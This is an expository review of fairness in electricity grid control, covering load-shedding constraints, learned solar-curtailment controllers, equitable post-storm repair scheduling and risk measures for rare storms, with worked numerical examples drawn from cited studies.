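Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a power mean that ranks outcomes in the same order. They point out that max-min fairness may devote everything to people who are very hard to help. If the far house used twenty times as much of the voltage range per kilowatt-hour as the near house, max-min would let each house export 0.43 kilowatt-hours. The near house would give up more than 8.5 kilowatt-hours of exports so that the far house could export that amount.

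They also describe a formula that sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. The formula is linear as long as the order stays the same, so its solution can still jump between extremes. In the two-house example, the far house exports nothing if the largest weight is below two thirds, and as much as its neighbour if it is above.

Need-weighted service instead assigns weights to particular customers. The operator minimises the weighted sum of cuts, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with a larger $w_i$ for a district where many people rely on medical equipment, for example. This protects that district, but because the formula is linear, the cuts can still fall mostly on whoever has the lowest weight.

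In *Fairly Extreme*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) tested such weights with conventional optimisation on a 14-node grid with ten loads. Doubling the weight on two loads reduced their average share of the total cut from 16% to 10%, but the average Gini coefficient of the cuts only fell from 0.86 to 0.85. The weights had shifted the burden onto other loads without spreading it more evenly. A designer who wants to protect certain loads and also spread the cuts more evenly can minimise $\sum_i w_i x_i^2$, or add a separate limit on inequality.

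### Limits on inequality

A limit of this kind lets the operator keep minimising cost while ruling out very unequal plans. Fang and colleagues, whose optimiser cut supply at only three of 11 nodes until they required it to share more evenly, wrote the requirement as

$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|s_i-s_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar s}\le\beta$$

Here $s_i=x_i/d_i$ is the share of its demand that node $i$ loses, $\bar s$ is the average share and $n$ is the number of nodes. The left side is the Gini coefficient of these shares. For two districts of equal size, it is the difference between their cuts divided by their total. With $\beta=0.5$ and the original linear costs, the first district would lose 15 MW and the second 45 MW.

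On Fang and colleagues' grid, a fairness cap below 0.3 spread the cuts over most nodes. A cap above about 0.8 had no effect because the cheapest plan already met it, so an operator could announce a fairness cap that changes nothing.

Sundar and colleagues propose a different limit, which they call ε-fairness:

$$\left(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt n\right)\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\ \le\ \sum_i x_i$$

If one load takes the whole cut, the square root equals the total, and the limit holds only for $\varepsilon=0$. If all $n$ loads lose the same amount, the square root is the total divided by $\sqrt n$, and the limit holds even for $\varepsilon=1$. Values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 set a minimum level of equality. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the two districts would lose 11.7 and 48.3 MW, so this setting is less demanding here than in Fang and colleagues' formula.

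This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle efficiently, so an engineer can add it to many existing models. Raising $\varepsilon$ can never reduce the total cut, and the problem may have no solution if $\varepsilon$ is too high.

Fairness limits worsened the main objective by widely different amounts in these studies. Fang and colleagues' strictest cap raised the cost by 1.27%. Sundar and colleagues tried 9,765 patterns of damage, each with five broken lines, and measured how much their limit raised the total cut above the minimum. The largest increase was 24% with $\varepsilon=0.1$, 142% with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 402% with $\varepsilon=0.9$. Perfect equality was possible in only 634 of the patterns.

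These are worst cases, but the type of emergency probably matters too. Fang and colleagues disconnected a power station, which left a general shortage that many customers could share. Broken lines can cut a customer off whatever the operator does. Suppose one of ten loads is isolated and loses 10 MW, while the other nine could have full supply. To satisfy ε-fairness with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the operator would have to cut each of the nine by about 1.4 MW. The total cut would rise from 10 MW to 22.6 MW, and the isolated customers would gain nothing.

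Philosophers object that a measure of equality can improve when some people lose and nobody gains, which they call the levelling-down objection. It applies to any rule that limits differences between people. Minimising the largest burden never requires such losses, but it doesn't prevent them either, because other people's burdens can grow without affecting the objective as long as they stay below the largest. The usual remedy is to minimise the total burden in a second calculation, while holding the largest burden at its minimum.

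Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, use three more limits:

$$s_i\le\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_j s_j,\qquad |s_i-s_j|\le\delta,\qquad \sum_i s_i v_i\le\kappa$$

The first limit stops any area from losing much more than the average share, the second caps the gap between any two areas, and the third ties the cuts to a feature $v_i$ such as age or income, scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network learns from solved examples which limits will matter, so that a computer can calculate the cuts within milliseconds. This is supervised learning, with no reward or trial and error.

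The limit involving $v_i$ protects areas where the feature is high, because neither $s_i$ nor $v_i$ can be negative. Zhou and colleagues say it should make the cuts independent of the feature. If $v_i$ is income, a rich area scores 1 and a poor one might score 0.2. With $\kappa=0.3$, the rich area can lose at most 30% of its supply, while the poor area can lose all of it. Using the poverty rate instead of income would reverse this. A designer who wanted independence could limit the correlation between the cuts and the feature.

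### Each time, over the year, or on average

Suppose two equal districts face ten identical 60 MW shortages in a year. The controller could cut 30 MW from each district every time, alternate the full cut between them, or toss a coin to decide which district takes it. Only the even split is fair at every shortage. Alternating is also fair over the year. The coin toss is fair only in expectation, with an 11% chance that one district takes eight or more of the ten cuts.

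The difference lies in when the formula takes the average. Let $u_i$ be the supply that district $i$ keeps, out of 100 MW, in one shortage. A coin toss leaves one district with 40 MW and the other with 100, so

$$\min_i\mathbb E[u_i]=70\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb E\left[\min_i u_i\right]=40$$

The expression on the left gives the same value to the coin toss and the even split, which leaves each district with 70 MW. A controller that maximises the expression on the right would choose the even split over the coin toss. Utilities often disconnect whole feeders, though, so an even split may not be possible, and alternating between the districts is then the practical option.

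A policy needs a memory to alternate cuts between districts. If it observes the same thing at every shortage, it will either cut the same district each time or choose at random with the same probabilities. The designer has to add information to the observation, such as each district's total cuts so far.

Cousins and colleagues show this with small theoretical examples. In one, each of two actions gives a point to a different person. Without memory, the best max-min policy is to choose at random, which gives each person half a point on average. A third action that gives both people two thirds of a point is better than any random choice between the first two, although neither person would choose it for themselves. In another example, one person starts with a one-point advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9, fairness requires the policy to favour that person only 44% of the time from then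 on. The situation looks the same whoever had the advantage, so the policy has to depend on what happened before.

Training is harder too, because the smaller of two annual totals isn't a sum of rewards from each step. The designer can give the whole fairness reward at the end of the year, but then it is hard to tell which earlier decisions helped. The designer can also reward each step by how much it changes the fairness score so far. These changes add up to the final score if there is no discounting.

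The designer must also decide how the period ends. If the totals reset on 31 December and a district loses power that evening, that outage won't count in the district's favour when later cuts are assigned. A rolling twelve-month total would avoid this.

### Learned controllers that share out solar cuts

Solar panels on residential streets have been a convenient test for learned fairness, because the households at the end of the cable tend to lose the most output. Wei and colleagues trained one controller to decide, every half-hour, how much to curtail each of ten simulated households. Its reward was

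$$r_t=\sum_h\left[(1-a_{h,t})-w_1\,g(v_{h,t})\right]-w_2 f$$

where $a_{h,t}$ is the share of household $h$'s output that the controller curtails, $g$ is how far the voltage strays outside its limits, and $f$ is a penalty for unfairness. They tried three versions of $f$, based on the largest amount curtailed, the largest proportion of exportable power curtailed, and the smallest export. Each could apply every half-hour or to the whole day. For the whole-day versions, the controller also observed each household's curtailment so far, and received the fairness penalty once, at the end of the day.

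The table gives the average curtailment per household. The paper reports it in kilowatts, although a total over time would normally be in kilowatt-hours.

| What the penalty equalises | Every half-hour | Over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Amount curtailed | 3.25 | 3.02 |
| Proportion curtailed | 3.64 | 4.11 |
| Amount exported | 3.75 | 7.09 |

For exports, fairness over a whole day needed nearly twice as much curtailment as fairness at every step. It should have needed no more, because daily fairness is a looser requirement that lets a controller make up in the afternoon for an uneven morning. One penalty a day may have been too little to learn from, or the penalty may have been larger in the whole-day version.

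Wei and colleagues compared the learned controller with an optimiser that had complete information about the network. When the fairness objective was to curtail equal amounts, the learned controller did slightly worse on both cost and equality. Under the other two fairness standards, it achieved a lower Gini coefficient than the optimiser, but the coefficient measured inequality in the amounts curtailed, which neither of those standards was meant to reduce.

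The reward also differs from the stated aim of lowering electricity bills. It measures the share of output each household keeps and does not include electricity prices, so losing half the output of a small array in the early morning counts as much as losing half the output of a large one when power is expensive.

Vassallo, Benzerga and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks*, used a simulated street of 20 households, all with solar panels. Their controller trained on about four months of data in 15-minute steps and faced the remaining eight months as a test. It set the reactive power of each inverter, which helps to regulate voltage but can use up capacity that the solar output needs. The reward added three terms, for voltage, for keeping the controller's actions small, and for fairness. The fairness term was

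$$-\sum_i|\bar c_t-c_{i,t}|$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is household $i$'s curtailment and $\bar c_t$ is the average. Without control, the voltage left its limits in more than 2,000 time steps. All three versions of the controller removed these violations, at very different cost:

| Terms in the reward | Energy curtailed | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage only | 20.7 MWh | 44% |
| Voltage and small actions | 2.65 MWh | 5.6% |
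| Voltage, small actions and fairness | 8.77 MWh | 18% |

The voltage-only controller appeared fair when measured by the Gini coefficient, probably because it curtailed everyone so heavily. The fairness term has the same weakness, since it gives a perfect score if every household loses all its output. Wei and colleagues' penalty on the largest amount curtailed would be at its highest in that case.

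Adding the fairness term more than tripled the total curtailment, and the average household lost about 440 kilowatt-hours. Without the term, the total was only enough for about six households to lose that much each. If it was spread across more households than that, the fairness term could have left every household worse off.

The physics of the cable probably doesn't explain all of this increase. On an idealised street of $n$ identical houses, equal cuts require $2n/(n+1)$ times as much curtailment as cutting only the last house, which is 1.9 times for 20 houses and never reaches 2. This rough comparison ignores reactive power, but it suggests that the weights or the training contributed to the increase. The result wasn't consistently fair either. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 0.95 at different moments, and the controller had no memory, so it couldn't compensate a household later.

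More recently, *An Explainable Equity-Aware P2P Energy Trading Framework for Socio-Economically Diverse Microgrid* (Theja and Pal, 2025) simulated 50 households that share solar panels and batteries. An optimiser schedules the energy to minimise cost, and a learned policy adjusts the weight on each household's cost based on how unequal the previous schedule was. The paper reports that inequality fell over time.

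This arrangement is attractive because people can read the weights and because the weights carry some memory from one day to the next. Fixed linear weights would keep favouring the same households, whereas changing weights can favour different households in turn, much as the multiplier in Lagrangian training rises after a breach and falls afterwards. The arrangement still needs a fairness standard, because somebody has to specify which inequality the learned policy is rewarded for reducing.

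### Choosing the groups

On a large grid, designers usually compare groups instead of households, and where they draw the boundaries can change how cuts are shared. Suppose an operator minimises the sum of squared cuts across two identical districts during a 60 MW shortage. Each district loses 30 MW. If the second district is then split in two, each of the three districts loses 20 MW, so the area of the old second district loses 40 MW in total. Using proportions weighted by population avoids this error, but someone still has to decide which differences between people matter.

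In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues tested a common approach, directing money to areas that score highly on a vulnerability index. They used conventional optimisation on a synthetic grid resembling the one in Texas. The operator had $1 billion to bury lines and, over five days of high fire risk, had to switch off any dangerous line it had not buried.

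The rules imitated Justice40, a Biden administration initiative that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. Some versions required vulnerable areas to receive 40% of the budget, and others required them to receive 40% of the reduction in outages. The researchers identified these areas with either the government's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST) or the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

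The table gives the percentage of electricity demand that went unserved.

| Plan | Everyone | Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22 | 2.52 |
| Minimise total outages | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 40% of budget, CEJST | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| 40% of budget, SVI | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 40% of outage reduction, CEJST | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 40% of outage reduction, SVI | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Minimise the worst group's outages | 0.49 | 0.75 |

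Every spending plan was better than burying no power lines. But compared with a plan that ignored vulnerability, all four index-based plans increased outages overall. Three of them also increased outages for Indigenous residents, and the fourth reduced those outages only slightly.

Pollack and colleagues blame what they call "the curse of aggregation". An index gives one score to a whole census tract. Even in the Texas tracts where Indigenous people are most numerous, they make up less than 5% of residents, so their poverty hardly affects the score. The indices were also almost unrelated to fire risk. Adjusting the CEJST to use only wildfire risk within Texas didn't solve the problem.

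The 40% rule itself was also weak. About 40% of Texas tracts count as vulnerable under the CEJST and 38% under the SVI, so the rule required giving them little more than a proportional share of the money. Some of that money went to thinly populated places or expensive lines, where each dollar prevented fewer outages.

Minimising the outages of the worst-affected group worked better for Indigenous residents but caused more outages for everyone else. The objective covered five racial and ethnic groups, and the optimiser calculated which was worst off. Groups not on the list, such as people who use ventilators at home, would get no such protection. The model also assumes that outages at a node affect all its residents equally, so in practice it protects the places where Indigenous people live, and most of the people it helps there belong to other groups.

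Two versions of this study show levelling down unusually clearly. In 2024, Pollack and colleagues combined the worst-group objective with the rule on outage reduction and the government's index. Indigenous residents lost 0.79% of their demand, Black residents 0.70% and Asian residents 0.71%, and the researchers praised this plan for its relative fairness. In the 2025 version, Indigenous residents still lost 0.79%, but Black residents lost 0.07% and Asian residents 0.19%. Most of the earlier equality had come from power cuts that helped nobody. The later version adds a final step that minimises total outages once the decisions about lines are fixed, which probably explains the difference.

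Group data can also be out of date. The Texas study combined population figures from the 2010 census with weather from June 2021, by which time many people would have moved. A live controller would have the same problem unless somebody kept updating its data.

Equality law may also be an obstacle, because in some countries it restricts decisions that treat people differently by race, even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. One option is to keep group data out of the controller. The controller would limit the hours of outage on each feeder, and an auditor would use the group data to compare the results between groups. This avoids giving anyone priority by race, but it can't correct a disadvantage that outage hours don't show, such as living in a home that gets cold quickly.

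### Paying people instead

For some burdens, it may be better to leave the controller unchanged and compensate whoever loses. Vassallo and colleagues' cheaper controller curtailed 2.65 MWh, while the one with the fairness term curtailed 8.77 MWh. At 22 Australian cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Wei and colleagues assume for much of the day, the lost power is worth an average of A$29 for each of the 20 households with the cheaper controller and A$96 with the fairness term. Sharing the smaller loss through the households' bills would therefore leave the average household A$67 better off than adding the fairness term.

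The scheme needs a network company willing to run it and an estimate of how much each household would have exported, which could come from a neighbour's panels. Neither requirement seems a serious obstacle where the loss is purely financial.

Compensation is much less convincing for power cuts. A later payment doesn't keep a ventilator running or warm a flat during a cold night. If the payment depends on the value of lost load, it may also be lowest for people with the least money. The case for protecting people through the controller's own limits is therefore stronger for these burdens, even if the total is somewhat worse.

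Requiring the operator to pay for each power cut can also change what the controller does, because the payment becomes part of the cost the controller minimises. A flat rate per kilowatt-hour keeps that cost linear, so the same district may still take every cut. If the rate rises each time the same household loses power, repeated cuts become more expensive, and minimising cost favours spreading them across households.

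## Deciding who is reconnected first after a storm

During a power shortage, an operator can spread the cuts across districts or rotate them. After a hurricane, the lines are broken and a district has no power until a repair crew reaches it, so the order of the crew's visits determines how long each district waits.

Suppose one crew has to repair three areas, which need 2, 4 and 12 hours of work. If it starts with the shortest job, and travel takes no time, power returns after 2, 6 and 18 hours, an average of 8.7. Starting with the longest job raises the average to 15.3. Taking the shortest job first always gives the lowest average, so a controller rewarded for a low average outage leaves the worst-damaged area until last, often a place with old poles and overgrown trees.

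Counting households instead of areas changes the order. In *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (Xu and Tang, 2020), an official at the city utility in Tallahassee, Florida, says that an available truck would go to a neighbourhood of 3,000 before one of 300. Starting with the larger neighbourhood minimises the total hours that households spend without power if both repairs take equally long. But if the larger neighbourhood needs six hours and the smaller one 30 minutes, starting with the smaller one gives a slightly lower total (19,650 household-hours, compared with 19,950).

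Researchers have started to train policies for this task because damage reports arrive gradually, whereas conventional crew scheduling, as Nazari and colleagues point out, assumes that the operator already knows the damage. Most of this work aims to restore power quickly. Amani and Ardali (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, judge their learned dispatcher on energy not supplied, the time taken to restore critical loads, and travel distance. *Learning Optimal Crew Dispatch for Grid Restoration Following an Earthquake* (2025) likewise emphasises faster recovery. A dispatcher that minimises energy not supplied gives twice as much weight to a household that uses twice as much electricity.

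### Repair requests as a stand-in for need

In *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a learned dispatcher with an explicit limit on inequality. They worked with the city of Tallahassee, where Hurricane Michael cut power to almost every customer in October 2018. Officials told them that it was hard to know which homes had power after a hurricane. The city therefore often set the repair order by how many requests residents of each area submitted through 311, its service for non-emergency problems.

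Crews ended 40% of the outages within two days, but more than 12% of residents waited over four days. Areas that sent ten or fewer requests had outages 34.19% longer than the rest. Outage length also correlated with average income (−0.61), so poorer areas tended to wait longer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that residents of disadvantaged areas know less about how to file requests, file fewer of them, and so wait longer.

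The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. An area with few households sends few requests, and a utility that favours large neighbourhoods would reach it late even if nobody looked at the requests. Poorer areas may also have older equipment that takes longer to fix. A possible bias in the other direction is that people who wait longer have more time to complain, which would add requests in the slowest areas and make the gap look smaller than it is.

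Xu and Tang studied the same city and storm and found the opposite pattern in who reports outages. They compared 665 households that reported an outage in the first two days with a random sample of 3,000 that didn't. Only 5.2% of residents had power again by the end of those two days, so a long wait could hardly have caused the early reports. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, the odds that a minority household reported an outage were about 2.3 times those of a white household. Households in poorer neighbourhoods were also more likely to report one.

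Requests were associated with faster repairs. Smart-meter readings of each home's half-hourly consumption showed that each extra request from a small census area went with a 1.2% shorter outage, or about 11% for ten requests. Minority households waited 11% longer than white ones among households that filed nothing, but 14% less among those that filed. Xu and Tang describe these results as correlations because they had no data on tree cover or blocked roads.

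They also found that richer neighbourhoods waited longer, by about 5% for every additional $10,000 of median income, which officials attributed to trees. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite correlation, probably partly because Xu and Tang adjusted for the age of the house, among other things. If poorer people live in older houses with worse wiring outside, this adjustment removes some of the disadvantage included in the raw correlation. The studies also use different counting methods. A thinly populated area can have a high rate of reporting and still send fewer than ten requests.

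The city could test the effect of requests directly by sending reminders to randomly chosen neighbourhoods before the next storm. But more requests may not help everyone. One official described a minority neighbourhood of 50 scattered homes where poles were still leaning six or seven days after the hurricane. The utility knew about the damage but had put denser places first.

*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) supports the general worry about requests with evidence from another city, New York. It compared buildings in similar physical condition and found that some neighbourhoods under-reported heating and hot-water problems, with differences by income and language. Such comparisons are difficult because researchers rarely observe a problem that nobody reports, as *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains. They have to estimate the true number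 of problems from other evidence, such as the condition of the building.

Power cuts are an exception, because meter records can later show which homes lost supply without reporting it. A dispatcher rewarded for clearing requests would lose nothing by ignoring an unreported outage. Scoring it on metered outages instead would give it a reason to restore power to those homes.

### Why a learned policy may prefer predictable areas

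Sparse records could also harm poorer areas by making repair times harder to predict. A dispatcher learns to predict how long each repair will take from past requests, so its predictions are less certain where people have filed few. Jiang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to favour actions with predictable results, so these areas would wait longer.

Suppose area A always needs 10 hours of work, while area B needs either 4 or 14, with equal probability. Starting with B gives an expected average outage of 14 hours, and starting with A gives 14.5. A policy that maximises expected return should start with B. But a cautious policy that ranks areas by their longest likely repair time starts with A, because 10 hours is less than 14. If B is a poor area, its residents then wait longer because its repair time is uncertain.

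The average-outage reward doesn't create this preference, so it must come from the learning method or the predictions. Jiang and colleagues cite conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed set of records and is designed to give low estimates to actions the records barely cover. This supports their claim for methods of that kind, but less so for a policy trained in a simulator, as theirs is. They don't test the preference separately.

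Their remedy begins with the predictions. For each area, a model based on decision trees estimates a low and a high repair time, $q_{lo}$ and $q_{hi}$, which should contain the actual time in 90% of cases. The researchers then check these intervals on records they kept out of the training. For each record they calculate

$$E_i=\max\left(q_{lo}(x_i)-y_i,\ y_i-q_{hi}(x_i)\right)$$

where $x_i$ describes the area and $y_i$ is the actual repair time. The score is positive if the repair time fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. They sort the scores, find the value that about 90% of them don't exceed, and move both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. If the value is 1.5 hours, a prediction of 2 to 6 hours becomes 0.5 to 7.5.

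The standard version of this method pools all the records, so its 90% coverage holds only on average. If two-thirds of the records come from richer areas, the intervals could be right 96% of the time there and 78% of the time in poorer ones. Jiang and colleagues calculate a separate correction for each of three income groups, so that each group should reach 90%. The formula needs at least nine records in a group, and with exactly nine, the correction is the largest of the nine scores.

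In their tests, all three groups reached the target. The intervals for low-income areas were also 11.4% shorter than with the pooled version, which is surprising because raising coverage normally widens them. A possible reason is that their final formula also includes each area's income group as an input to the tree model, which may have improved its predictions.

Areas with equal coverage can still differ in how predictable they are. An interval of 2 to 4 hours and one of 1 to 12 hours can both be right 90% of the time, and a cautious policy would still favour the area with the narrower interval. Preventing this requires a limit on the outages themselves.

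### Limiting the gap between income groups

Jiang and colleagues' policy sends one repair crew through 55 census tracts. At each step, it selects the next tract using every remaining tract's predicted interval, location, distance from the crew and income group. A fixed rule excludes tracts too far from the crew's current position, and this rule alone could delay repairs in remote tracts.

The policy receives its reward only after the last repair. The reward is the negative of the average outage duration across tracts, so a tract with 1,000 residents counts as much as one with 5,000. A separate constraint limits the difference between income groups, and training enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier.

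The constraint uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two groups of equal size, it can be calculated by sorting each group's outages from shortest to longest, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. Suppose three richer areas each lose power for 30 hours, while three poorer ones lose it for 10, 30 and 50. Both groups average 30 hours, so comparing averages would show no difference, but the Wasserstein distance is 13.3 hours.

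The distance also doesn't show which group waits longer. Reconnecting every poorer area ten hours early gives the same distance as reconnecting them all ten hours late. It also ignores differences within a group, so it can be zero even if one area in each income group waits a week.

The table compares the method's results with those of some of the alternatives, averaged over ten experiments. The inequity column gives the largest Wasserstein distance between any two income groups.

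| Repair order | Average outage (hours) | Inequity |
|---|---|---|
| Actual order in 2018 | 57.5 | 17.3 |
| Nearest area first | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| Shortest total repair and travel time | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| ROPU, the best earlier method | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 45.8 | 8.7 |

Compared with ROPU, a learned route planner first developed for parcel pickups, the new method cut both the average outage, by 3.60% (1.7 hours), and inequity, by 14.19% (1.4 hours).

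How much the constraint contributed is less clear. ROPU has no equity constraint, yet it achieved 83% of the new method's reduction in inequity relative to the actual order. Gaps measured in hours tend to shrink when everyone waits less, and better routes shorten the wait. Jiang and colleagues don't report results for their method without the constraint, so its effect can't be separated from that of better predictions and routes. Their method also exceeded the limit of 8 they set for the constraint, with an average result of 8.7.

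These results come from simulations using one city's records for one year, which included one major hurricane, and nobody has tried the method in the field. The comparison with the utility's actual restoration order makes every algorithm in the table look better than it should. The utility had to coordinate several crews on a connected network, while the simulation treats each area as a separate job, so fixing a line in one area never restores power to another.

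### Even service or priority for the vulnerable

A model that includes the network can show when fairness requires a different repair order and when it only requires sharing power differently. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Restoring Power Fairly*. It uses conventional optimisation rather than learning, and assumes that the operator knows all the damage from the start. They test it on a standard network with 33 connection points. Six broken lines split the network into seven areas, and ten crew members have 24 hours to repair the lines.

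When lost supply is valued at $2,000 per megawatt-hour everywhere, the cheapest plan reconnects areas with more demand first and leaves one small area, which has no generators of its own, without power for 17 hours. That area can then have at most 7 hours of supply in the day, however evenly power is shared afterwards, so only an earlier repair or a local power source would help.

Mao and colleagues define horizontal fairness as giving every connection point a similar share of the electricity it needs, and pursue it with alpha-fairness or max-min fairness. Vertical fairness gives priority to vulnerable communities by solving

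$$\min\ \max_i\ \mathrm{SVI}_i\,h_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\ge\beta\,y_i^{\alpha}$$

where $\mathrm{SVI}_i$ is the Social Vulnerability Index at point $i$ and $h_i$ is the supply it misses, expressed in hours. The constraint is a floor. Each point's average service $y_i$ must be at least a fraction $\beta$ of its service $y_i^{\alpha}$ under the horizontal plan.

The next table shows what the worst-served point receives under several plans, converted into hours of full supply.

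| Plan | Worst-served point (hours out of 24) | Cost | Energy served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 7 | – | – |
| Horizontal ($\alpha=2$), cost rise capped at 25% | 10 | +8.6% | −1.0% |
| Horizontal, max-min | 14 | +52.4% | −5.8% |
| Vertical, no floor | 8.9 | +76.4% | −8.4% |
| Vertical, floor of 75% | 14 | +76.5% | −8.4% |

Shortening the outage at the worst-served point by three hours costs little, but shortening it by another four costs much more. Raising the cap from 25% to 50% didn't change the plan, because crews can only repair whole lines and the max-min plan, which does the most for the worst-served point, lies just above 50%. An operator who tested only these caps might wrongly conclude that spending more wouldn't make the plan fairer.

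The last column understates the max-min plan's effect on customers. The reported costs imply that unserved energy rose from about 4.8 to 8.8 megawatt-hours, so the 5.8% fall in energy served corresponds to an increase of more than 80% in unserved energy.

A vulnerability-weighted objective can also leave people with low scores unprotected. The best achievable value of $\mathrm{SVI}_i h_i$ was 30, so a community scoring 5 could miss at most 6 hours of supply. One scoring 1 could miss 30 hours, which is longer than the whole test, so it had no protection. Adding the floor restored the worst-served point to 14 hours of supply with almost no loss elsewhere, so designers who weight outages by vulnerability have good reason to include one.

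The vulnerability scores were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the results show how the objective works but are not evidence about real communities. The formula also treats an hour's outage at a score of 5 as five times as bad as one at a score of 1. The index only ranks places by vulnerability, so it does not justify that ratio.

### Priority by population or by vulnerability

One way to avoid an arbitrary ratio is to model what an outage does to each household. *Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (Esmalian, Wang and Mostafavi, 2021) does this for Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. It simulates 2,500 households on a synthetic grid, using repair orders that were fixed in advance rather than learned. Surveys after three hurricanes provided data on how long different households could tolerate an outage, and in the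 model a household suffers hardship once its outage exceeds that limit.

The best repair order can depend on how long residents can manage without power, even when the average outage stays the same. Suppose a crew has to repair two neighbourhoods of equal size, and each takes a day. Residents of one can manage for a day without power, while residents of the other own generators and can manage for three. The average wait is a day and a half in either order. Nobody suffers hardship if the crew starts with the neighbourhood that has no generators, but half the residents do if it starts with the other.

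In the simulation, a plan that repaired critical components first and local lines in random order left about 54% of households in hardship on the worst day. Giving priority either to populous areas or to those with high SVI scores reduced this to about 47%. The two plans distributed the benefit differently:

| Priority | Change in probability of hardship, racial minorities | Change, white households |
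|---|---|---|
| Population | −2% | −4% |
| SVI | −8% | +4% |

Prioritizing by population helped both groups but helped white households more. Prioritizing by SVI helped minority households considerably but left white households somewhat worse off. In the Texas study of buried power lines, most plans based on a vulnerability index made outages worse for Indigenous residents. An index may work better within one urban county, where the groups it is meant to help probably make up a larger share of the population in the areas it selects.

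The repair order made little difference after a category 1 hurricane, the weakest type. Priority by population produced the least overall hardship after category 3, but priority by SVI did slightly better after category 4, when the gap between vulnerable households and others was wider. In the strongest storms, either order reduced hardship more than adding repair crews did, though extra crews were effective in weaker storms.

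## Why controllers fail under conditions they were not trained for

Severe storms are rare, so a learned controller may train on hundreds of ordinary days for each storm. Its specification can leave it unprepared in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Averaging over scenarios gives rare events little weight, a fixed penalty for collapse counts every blackout as equally bad, and an event that never occurs in the training scenarios has no weight at all.

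### One storm in a thousand days

Suppose a set of training scenarios covers 1,000 days, including one severe storm. Policy A has a cost of 1 on an ordinary day and 500 on the day of the storm. Policy B keeps more power in reserve, so its cost is 1.6 on an ordinary day and 50 on the day of the storm.

| Criterion (lower is better) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all days | 1.50 | 1.65 |
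| Mean of the worst 1% of days | 50.9 | 6.4 |
| Either mean, with the storm removed from the data | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training minimises the mean over all days, so it chooses A. Compared with B, A saves about 599 on the ordinary days and loses 450 in the storm. A company that can set the savings aside for repairs might reasonably accept this trade-off, but it is much worse for a household that has no heating during the storm.

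B is better on the mean of the ten worst days. But A is better on every day outside the storm, so if the storm is missing from the data, A is better by any sensible criterion calculated from the remaining days.

B would be better even on the ordinary mean if such storms came more often than once in 751 days. A record with one storm in 1,000 days is not enough to tell whether they do.

The same imbalance affects grid control when there is no storm. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) reports that learned controllers often end up doing nothing, because the default layout is satisfactory most of the time and better ones are rare.

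A simple remedy is to train more often on the difficult days. If the storm appears twice in the training data instead of once, B already has the better mean (1.70, against 2.00 for A). Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 controller that trained more often on difficult episodes, with difficulty judged partly by how the grid fared when nobody acted. The remedy works only for events that somebody has recorded or simulated, and the designer has to choose how much to exaggerate their frequency.

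### When every blackout costs the same

If the reward instead gives every collapse a fixed penalty of 50, both policies lose 50 in the storm, and A loses less on every other day. A's mean loss over the worst 1% of days is now lower too, at 5.9 against 6.4, because the reward no longer reflects that A's blackout is ten times as bad.

A fixed penalty can also lead a controller to risk the larger of two disasters. Suppose one action carries a 2% risk of blacking out a town of 10,000 people, and another carries a 1% risk of blacking out a region of ten million. With a penalty of 300 for any collapse, the expected penalties are 6 and 3, so the controller chooses the second action. The expected number of people without power is 100,000 for that action, compared with 200 for the first.

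The remedy is to make the penalty grow with the number of people affected and the length of the outage. In Grid2Op, this requires the optional feature that lets an episode continue after a disconnection.

### Averaging only the worst days

Economists call the mean of the worst outcomes conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a cost $X$ and a confidence level $\alpha$, the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, is the smallest amount that the cost stays within with probability at least $\alpha$. Then

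$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\left[\max\left(X-\text{VaR}_\alpha(X),\,0\right)\right]$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, policy A's value at risk is 1, because at least 99% of days cost no more than that. The storm has a probability of 0.001, and its cost exceeds the value at risk by 499, so the CVaR is $1+100\times0.001\times499=50.9$.

*Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to prepare local grids for rare and damaging events. It defines CVaR by a common shorthand, the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. This is correct when costs vary continuously. In the storm example, though, A costs at least 1 every day, so the shorthand would average all 1,000 days and rank A as better. An engineer who applies the shorthand to a short list of scenarios could easily write an objective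 that looks risk-averse but is the ordinary mean.

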